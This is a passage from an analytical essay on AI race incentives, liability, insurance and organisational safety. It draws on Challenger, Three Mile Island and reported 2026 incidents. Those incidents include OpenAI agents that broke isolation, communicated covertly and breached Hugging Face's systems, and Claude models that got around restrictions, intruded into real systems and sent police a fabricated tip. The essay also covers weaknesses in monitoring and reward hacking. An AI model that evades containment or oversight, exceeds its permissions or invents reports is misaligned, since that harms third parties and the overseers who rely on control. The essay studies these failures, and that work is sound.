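| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
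| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information raises the danger because teams can see when cutting safety would benefit them. Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by 0.2. At *e* = 1 the second team prefers any chance of success to losing, so it will cut its own safety to overtake whenever it can. The leader is secure only if its safety level is no more than 0.2, because then the second team could not catch up even with no precautions. The leader therefore accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If it were ahead by 1 or more, it could be completely safe without being overtaken. But with two teams at µ = 2, three out of four races have a gap smaller than 1. Teams that know nothing about capabilities cannot tell whether a race is close, and at these values cutting safety does not benefit them on average.

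When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take more risks. In a two-team race at *e* = 1, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, while a team with the maximum capability of 2 takes no risk. The danger then comes from races in which every team is weak. More competitors usually mean more danger, but if capability matters enough, adding teams can reduce the danger because at least one is more likely to be strong. At µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

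### What the result depends on

The percentages are illustrative and depend heavily on µ. Five teams at *e* = 1 that know nothing about capabilities have a 60 per cent chance of disaster at µ = 2 and none at µ = 5. Nobody has measured µ for real AI development, and it may differ between precautions. Testing a system before release can delay it by a month, while keeping a log of what the system does may take almost no time.

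The race model also assumes that the first team to finish takes the only prize. Companies that sell chatbots can come second and still have customers, which makes losing less painful and so has the same effect as a lower *e*. The assumption fits better if the first developer to automate AI research would pull far ahead of everyone else. The teams in the model also make their choices only once, with no chance to bargain or to punish a reckless rival.

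For assessing incentives, the most important assumption in a simple race model is that nobody outside the race can reward or punish the developers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, take a more hopeful view of ordinary commercial incentives. Customers avoid products they believe to be dangerous, courts make manufacturers pay for injuries, and companies want to keep their good reputations. These pressures can make safety profitable, although they weaken if buyers can't judge how safe a product is or if the harm falls on people who never bought it.

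Where incentives to act responsibly are too weak, Askell and colleagues see a cooperation problem that companies may be able to solve. They name five conditions that help: trust that others will act responsibly, a large shared gain if everyone does, a large shared loss if nobody does, little harm to a company that is careful when others are not, and little advantage for one that is careless when others are careful. They also warn that people often focus too much on who is ahead and too little on shared gains and losses, so they overestimate how much their interests conflict.

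It is easy to add an outside penalty to the race model and see how much it might help. Suppose that the team whose AI causes a disaster also loses an amount *L*, measured on the scale where success is worth 1. For teams that know nothing about capabilities, repeating the calculation gives

*s* = (µ(1 + *L*)/*n* + *L*)/(*e* + *L*).

With five teams, µ = 2 and *e* = 1, a penalty worth half the prize cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 27 per cent, and a penalty equal to the prize cuts it to 10 per cent. The race model is therefore compatible with much of what its critics argue. The main disagreement is over the size of the penalty, *L*, which depends on whether anyone could collect it after a disaster.

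### What people in the industry say about the race

Employees of frontier AI companies (which build the most capable models) signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July 2026, after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The statement says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. The 1,171 signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

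The signatories were self-selected, and most of their colleagues did not sign. The blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reports a count by Andrew Trask, who used LinkedIn for the size of each workforce and put the share of staff who signed at 9.8 per cent for Anthropic, 3.3 per cent for OpenAI and 1.9 per cent for Google, including DeepMind. The statement is good evidence that some of the people who direct the research see themselves as caught in a race, but not of how common that view is among those who did not sign.

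OpenAI and Anthropic both told CNN that they favoured being able to slow down, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign. He said that companies might have to pace development, but in a way that "does not feel like collusion among the frontier labs" (AFP, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare*, 2026). Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so the law that protects customers from cartels can also hinder an agreement on safety.

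Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* (Outlook Business) reproduced a post in which he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not understood what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Senior employees rarely concede so much in public, and Hubinger's reply makes Coxon's account harder to dismiss as one man's disappointment.

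In the race model, enmity means minding that a rival succeeds. Coxon instead describes people who doubt that their rivals will be careful, but the effect is similar. A team with no enmity might plan to run its project at a safety level of 0.8 and expect its rival to run at 0.3. It then believes that the world's chance of avoiding disaster is 50 percentage points higher if it wins, so it has a reason to give up a little safety to win. If the rival believes the same in reverse, both will cut safety. Better information would reduce this danger, since each could find out that the other was more careful than it had feared. The paper's warning concerns only information about how close a rival is to finishing, which has a different effect from information about its safety practices.

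A few days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. The other two depend on other companies and governments, and he noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

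Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has a particular interest in everyone slowing down at once, because it would keep its lead, and this is a reason to be careful about who writes the rules. We can infer little from that interest about whether the competitive pressure is real, and employees of companies trailing Anthropic also said that it was.

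### What the companies changed

Changes in company policy are better evidence of the effects of competition than statements, which are easy to make. In the clearest change, Anthropic removed a pledge from its safety framework in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, likewise identifies a collective action problem as the company's main justification: the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do.

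Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix lists what it will do in three situations that depend on rivals. Two of them concern only "highly capable" models, roughly those able to replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

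If Anthropic is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it promises to match them, delaying if necessary. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard for models of any ability, and Anthropic could match it at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do so, but not necessarily to delay.

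These promises closely resemble the behaviour of the leader in the race model, which gives up some of its lead to improve safety and can't do so once the lead is gone. They don't cover the most dangerous case, in which several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider a pause even in situations the appendix does not cover, but it does not commit to one. An analyst estimating the risk of a close race should give this statement much less weight than the old pledge, although that pledge lasted only until the company rewrote it.

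OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a narrower allowance for rivals, letting the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. That condition would still allow two companies to weaken their safeguards in response to each other, as long as each could point to a developer with weaker ones. Preventing this would depend on the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may change.

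Other changes went toward more caution. Over the summer, both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other protections, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by November, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Altman had said OpenAI would take up the idea too. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

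Amodei presents the evaluators as part of what he calls a race to the top, in which competition rewards safety. His best evidence comes from recruitment. When candidates chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This is the mechanism that Askell and colleagues had in mind, though Amodei heads Anthropic and his account makes the company look good. He also admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that a company that stays in the lead speeds up everyone else.

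The changes so far suggest that companies will act alone when a precaution causes little delay. Having evaluators on the premises and pausing some tests are useful and cause little delay. Slowing the development of better models is a greater sacrifice, and both companies want others to join in. Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator for its share sale suggests the same. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* interprets the filing to mean that the company will not pace development on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to build better AI.

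Earlier in 2026, the US government invoked national security to block the release of powerful new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. AFP reported that both companies complied voluntarily until the government reversed the orders. Neither company would hold back alone, but they did so when the government asked both of them to.

### When the damage is larger than the company

Courts can penalize a company after harm has occurred. In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with the states. The suits concern harms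 that affect people one at a time, which California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. A company can afford to pay for harms of this size, so the prospect of having to do so gives it a reason to prevent them.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). If an AI agent working for somebody else wipes a hospital's records, the hospital, unlike a customer, has no contract with the developer to rely on. Under ordinary negligence law, it would usually have to prove that somebody had been careless, which is hard if nobody can explain why the agent did it. The clause could therefore considerably raise the expected penalty for accidents of moderate size. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

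Liability deters much less when the damage exceeds what the company owns, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). The developer in the earlier example can earn $50 million by releasing early, with a 1 per cent chance of doing $8 billion of damage. If it owns only $3 billion, that is the most a court can take, so its expected bill falls from $80 million to $30 million and it releases the model. A stricter law would not help, because the developer could not pay the other $5 billion. The developer will also underspend on precautions, since it loses the same $3 billion whether an accident does $3 billion of damage or $8 billion.

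The largest AI companies have far more than $3 billion, but the accidents they describe are also larger. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi's account of its filing. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage were $300 billion, Anthropic's cash and investments would cover 44 per cent of it. Victims would also have to compete with cloud providers for that money, because the company has signed cloud computing agreements worth around $450 billion, most of which it cannot cancel.

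CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the market is expected to value the company at more than $1 trillion. A disaster would wipe out much of that value, so shareholders have a stronger reason for care than the company's cash alone would give them. But once the damage is enough to ruin the company, further damage does not strengthen that reason, and the lost share value does not compensate victims. After a disaster that killed most people, there would be no court and no shareholders, so *L* in the race model would be zero. Liability is therefore a reasonable safeguard against harms well within a company's means, but a poor one against the catastrophes that most concern people who write about AI risk.

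### Insurers as inspectors

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy when defendants can't pay damages, and drivers are commonly required to have it. If the law required the developer in the example to insure against the full $8 billion, an insurer would charge at least $80 million for the added risk, and the early release would no longer be profitable. The insurer might also have the model inspected.

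Steam boilers are the classic case of insurance making a technology safer. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* burst on the Mississippi and more than a thousand people died. The following year a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its engineers examined each boiler before the company insured it and returned regularly afterwards, and owners who wanted cover had to repair any faults they found. Because the company paid when a boiler exploded, it had a financial reason to inspect thoroughly. Boilers became much safer over the following decades, though insurance was not the only reason. States passed boiler laws, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a common code for building boilers.

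Legal scholars disagree about how far the case generalises. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers often regulate conduct well, and sometimes better than governments, because they collect data on losses, charge careless customers more, and lose money if they misjudge a risk. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz reply in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers regulate conduct much less than proponents claim. An insurer can profit from a dangerous activity if it sets the premium high enough, and it can cap or exclude coverage for risks it doesn't understand. If it pays for research into prevention, its competitors can use the results.

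Boilers suited the optimistic view unusually well. There were thousands of similar machines, they failed often enough for insurers to learn from the failures, inspectors could see corrosion, and even a large explosion would not bankrupt the industry. Some everyday AI products may come to resemble boilers. A chatbot that gives customers wrong refunds, for example, will do so often and for small amounts, and an insurer can test it in advance. For a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, insurers have no large set of similar failures to learn from and cannot test for the risk in advance, and the losses could bankrupt the industry.

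Many insurers have so far chosen to exclude AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities from AI. (AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusion.) Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI for use from January 2026. These clauses mostly concern businesses that use AI, but developers also have trouble getting cover. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for AI risks by October 2025 and was considering setting aside investors' money instead. This cover would pay for a thousandth of the losses from a $300 billion disaster.

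In its filing, Anthropic warns investors that even the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News reported. The company also describes the market for AI insurance as in its early stages and says it may be unable to buy cover on reasonable terms, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in such a document, but insurers' conduct supports this warning.

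When an insurer excludes AI errors from a hospital's policy, the hospital loses the insurer's inspections and a premium that might have indicated how dangerous the product was. But a hospital that must pay for its own AI errors may also think harder before it replaces a doctor's review, whereas insured people are sometimes careless because someone else will pay. Before counting insurance among the safeguards, an analyst should check what an organisation's policy excludes and whether the insurer has ever refused cover or demanded a repair. Exclusions don't show that a catastrophe is likely, because insurers also withdraw from risks they can't estimate.

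### Changing everyone's incentives at once

If neither courts nor insurers can charge a developer for the largest risks, a remaining option is a rule that binds all competitors, so that none falls behind by being careful. The best example of such a rule working worldwide is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These chemicals, used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers profited from selling CFCs even though the damage caused skin cancer in people all over the world.

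Substitutes for CFCs were possible but more expensive. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, cut back its search for them in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more while CFCs remained on sale. A company that switched alone would have lost business to the others and barely helped the ozone layer. In 1986, when new American rules were expected and scientists had just found a hole in the ozone over Antarctica, DuPont supported international limits. Under the treaty, the countries that joined agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. That created a market for substitutes, in which DuPont was well placed to compete. Countries later strengthened the treaty to require a complete phase-out. Every member of the United Nations joined, and they have since eliminated about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls.

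Phasing out CFCs was easier than a typical problem of cooperation for several reasons. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. The parties restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so staying out brought little advantage, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries with the cost. The United States, the largest economy, also had good reason to act whatever others did. Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the American government estimated at the time that controls would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone and $3.6 trillion if everyone acted. Scientists could also check compliance by measuring CFCs in the atmosphere. In 2018 they detected unexplained emissions of one banned CFC. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

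Frontier AI resembles CFCs in having few producers. Karpf's point about Anthropic's commercial interest is also less damaging than it looks, since DuPont stood to profit from the rule it supported and the rule still worked. But the differences between AI and CFCs are more discouraging. No substitute offers the benefits of faster AI development without the risk, and a training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere, so checking compliance would depend on people inside the companies, such as Amodei's evaluators. Most important, the United States expected to gain from giving up CFCs even if no other country did, whereas Anthropic argues that a careful developer that paused alone could leave the world less safe. So unlike the ozone treaty, which countries could start before everyone had joined, a treaty to slow AI would need to include the main competitors from the beginning or make staying out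 unprofitable.

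## Assessing the organisations that build and run AI

A company with every incentive to avoid an accident can still miss the warning signs, or see them and carry on. An assessor therefore needs to judge whether an organisation would notice a danger, act on it and learn from it. Sociologists have studied these abilities since the 1980s, mostly in nuclear plants, the armed forces and the US space programme, and they disagree about how far good organisation can prevent accidents.

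### Can good organisation make a complex system safe?

In March 1979 the main water pumps at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stopped. Backup pumps started, but their water could not get through because maintenance staff had left two valves closed. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, so the reactor lost cooling water. The control room light for that valve still went out, because it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

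Charles Perrow built his book *Normal Accidents* (1984) around this event. He attributed such accidents to the combination of interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system affect each other in ways its operators cannot foresee or even see at the time. Tight coupling means that one event follows another quickly, with little slack in which to stop or improvise. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a mistake in one department rarely spreads before someone can correct it.

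Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident, however hard its staff try to prevent one. Extra safeguards may not help, because each adds parts that can interact with the rest. Managers also face conflicting demands, because complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses. He therefore recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons instead of trying to run them better.

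Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to prove him wrong. On the deck of an aircraft carrier, planes land about a minute apart, close to fuel and weapons, and much of the crew is young and new, yet serious accidents are rare. The Berkeley group called such organisations high-reliability organisations and found that their members train constantly, check each other's work and learn from small irregularities. Senior officers decide routine matters, but in an emergency the decision passes to whoever knows most, and the most junior sailor can halt a landing. Karl Weick, a psychologist who developed the theory, describes a seaman who reported losing a tool on deck. Commanders diverted airborne planes to bases on land while the crew searched, and the next day they publicly commended the seaman.

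Each side chose cases that suited it, since Perrow started from accidents and the Berkeley group from good safety records. Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The case should have favoured the Berkeley group, because the armed forces had money, discipline and a strong motive to prevent accidents. They never had an accidental nuclear explosion, but Sagan found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing a fence and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into an order to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop interceptors carrying nuclear weapons. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted better, partly because a safeguard, the alarm, had caused the danger and partly because units often explained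 away their failures.

An assessor using Perrow's theory would ask about design, such as whether the organisation could separate the parts of its system or leave more time between steps. An assessor using the Berkeley research would ask about staff, and whether a junior employee has ever stopped something expensive and been thanked for it. Assessors can ask AI developers both questions, because developers choose how to set up their own tests. But good habits are likely to achieve less at a frontier AI company than on an aircraft carrier. A carrier's crew repeats the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, while a frontier AI company replaces its main technology every few months, so its staff have much less chance to learn how that technology fails.

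### How Challenger's engineers got used to damage

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets, allowing hot gas to escape.

Engineers had first seen gas damage to a ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The design allowed for no damage, but they accepted the risk because tests and calculations suggested that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and each joint had a second ring behind the first. They treated later damage within the same range as normal. When damage went beyond that range, they did new calculations and widened it. In July 1985 a manager at NASA, the US space agency, imposed a formal constraint on launching because of the rings, then waived it for every flight that followed.

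The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that people mostly followed the rules and that each decision they made looked reasonable compared with the previous one. She had expected to find managers who broke rules to keep to a schedule. In her account, schedule pressure mattered mainly because it had shaped what everybody regarded as acceptable.

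The night before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the rocket's manufacturer, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). That was the temperature of the coldest launch so far, after which they had found the worst leakage. NASA's managers pointed out that a joint had also leaked at 75°F. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which one of them told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat", and they then recommended launching. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that engineers normally had to prove a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove it was unsafe.

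The engineers had the data they needed. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty warmer ones. But the engineers' charts had left out the flights without damage, so the pattern was hard to see. The failure was therefore partly analytical, and a culture in which everyone felt free to speak would not have been enough to prevent it.

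Past success also reassured people more than it should have. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been (24/25)²⁴, or about 38 per cent. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 and working engineers at about 1 in 100. Over the whole programme NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

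NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after insulating foam struck its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. NASA had the formal reviews and backup parts that the Berkeley research recommends, but before the Challenger accident the backup O-ring had at first made damage to the main one look tolerable. An assessor should therefore compare the faults an organisation accepts today with its original specification, because comparing them with last month's faults will usually be reassuring.

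### Dangers that people already knew about

Perrow's theory emphasises combinations of failures that nobody foresaw. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that people knew about the hazards behind many disasters but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. It argues that AI developers are repeating this mistake by treating a model's good test scores, such as a high AUC (area under the curve, a common measure of how well a model sorts cases), as evidence that the whole system around the model is safe.

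One of their cases is Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk staff found in a test that rising interest rates would hurt its bond holdings, and they responded by changing the assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank. Another case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem had worked well in a military tanker, although it differed in important ways on the new airliner. After the first crash, in October 2018, the US aviation regulator estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about fifteen more over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came within five months of the first.

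Even Three Mile Island partly fits this argument. In 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at a plant in Ohio, where operators also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged his company to send out new instructions, but they did not reach Three Mile Island before the accident there in 1979.

The argument is weakened by relying only on cases that ended badly. Every large organisation has a file of known hazards, most of which never hurt anyone. If a company receives 1,000 warnings a year and five are serious, an investigator can always find the one that preceded an accident. Some of the cases are also less clear than they look. Kroll and colleagues link the loss of the submarine USS *Scorpion* in 1968 to an overhaul that the navy had cut short, but the cause of the sinking is still disputed. An earlier warning is therefore weak evidence of a bad organisation,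 and how the organisation sorted and answered its warnings is better evidence.

Kroll and colleagues distinguish between letting people raise a concern and agreeing beforehand that a certain kind of concern will settle the matter. They cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the group saw the role as a formality. Their positive example is the "error budget" that large internet companies use. Managers might agree, for instance, that a service may be down for 0.1 per cent of the time, or 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once outages have used up that time, the company holds back new features. Executives can overrule this, but they have to do so openly and explain it later. The method works partly because an outage costs the company itself money. Harm to outsiders often doesn't, so companies would probably need pressure from regulators to keep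 to a similar budget for safety while racing competitors.

### What OpenAI saw before the breach

During tests of hacking ability in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart and offline cooperated to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had at least three earlier chances to intervene. In late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw unauthorised communication by an agent and forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the same kind of communication, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team made repairs and the tests resumed, but those leading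 the response did not realise that the agents had been communicating or why it mattered.

The intrusion peaked from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer the next day to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

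Perrow's theory explains part of this. OpenAI had designed the tests to be independent, and the agents connected them in a way its engineers had not planned for. But more than six weeks passed between the first sighting and the breach, which is a lot of slack compared with a nuclear plant. The decision of 27 June looks like normalised deviance, since staff saw a forbidden behaviour and let the test go on, but a single decision does not establish a pattern, and OpenAI has not explained its reasoning. The best-supported explanation is simpler. Different people held different pieces of the evidence, and those who could have put them together did not have them all.

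OpenAI also had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring knowing what to look for. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff had already received one in June.

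OpenAI has promised changes that address this problem. It says it will set clearer rules for when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This returns the burden of proof to those who want to continue, where Boisjoly thought it belonged. If, hypothetically, a pause costs $50,000 and a breach costs $20 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is genuine exceeds 1 in 400. Staff who pause only when they think a breach is likely will therefore let far too many tests continue.

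The rule applies only if someone first rates an alert as severe, and on the available evidence the June alert might not have qualified. OpenAI wrote in its summary that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, which admits a failure of judgement. The full technical report, as Axios quoted it, has the weaker "could have", which admits only a missed opportunity.

### What Anthropic found late

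Anthropic's incidents mostly concern the first ability, noticing. On 9 October 2026 the company reported several kinds of unintended behaviour by its Claude models on real websites. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in most of them, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In the most embarrassing case, a model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder.

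An Anthropic model sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July. The company discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to report it, so the stricter notification rules that the White House has since insisted on could have removed only about a tenth of the delay. The police had not noticed the tip either. Their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so a safeguard outside the company limited the harm.

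Anthropic already had reason to look for such behaviour. It wrote that on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, it began to review records of its own hacking tests and stopped all such tests. The review found three intrusions into real systems, the earliest from April. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reported that a fourth case, from January, came to light only in September. The false tip came from another kind of test, in which a model tried out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and the July review, though quick, was evidently too narrow to find it.

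These failures arose partly between organisations, as Anthropic and its partner could each have checked the connection and neither did so effectively. An assessor who interviews only the developer's staff may hear that the partner was responsible for isolation, while the partner's staff may say that the developer was.

The company has a better record on acting once it sees a problem. In April 2026 it stopped making changes to its training environments for about a month to look for tasks that rewarded cheating, and found faults in more than 10 per cent of them, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*. The pause was expensive, and no public scandal forced it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that after the summer's incidents Anthropic moved staff onto security work, and each team had to meet set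 criteria before going back to its old job. In October it cut off internet access for Claude in all internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour. Both measures resemble an error budget, because Anthropic set the condition for resuming work before anybody was impatient to resume.

### Who investigates

An organisation that investigates itself may learn a lot and still avoid the most uncomfortable questions. OpenAI (2026) says that its own review had outside advisers and that its Safety and Security Committee oversaw it. The company also invited in two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in unusual detail the terms on which the three worked.

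The natural comparison is with air crashes. In the United States, the NTSB, the board that examined the Tempe crash, investigates them. It has been fully independent of the transport department since 1975.

| | Hugging Face inquiry | NTSB investigation of an air crash |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions | The board decides what to examine |
| Time | Six days on site between 29 July and 16 August | Usually a year or more |
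| Evidence | OpenAI supplied about 1,300 records of agents' work, and nine researchers answered questions | The board can demand documents and testimony |
| Company decisions | Out of scope, including safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies | In scope, including management and regulators |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | The board decides what to publish, and companies can submit their views |
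| Money | No fee, but about $400,000 of free computing credits | Public funds |

The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, so it excluded the sighting in late May. The alert of 27 June fell within those dates, but the seven questions were about the agents' behaviour, not how staff responded to it. The inquiry therefore could not establish who knew what or who could have stopped the tests, and outsiders still depend on OpenAI's own account for that information.

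Wijk and colleagues produced a valuable report all the same. OpenAI twice invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data, and they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. They also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting decisions. Any investigator who depends on such invitations has a similar reason to soften criticism. For serious incidents, METR wants more access, including the chance to run the models involved, interview staff and search training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Its researchers could not run the main model in this case. METR has since signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four intrusions too.

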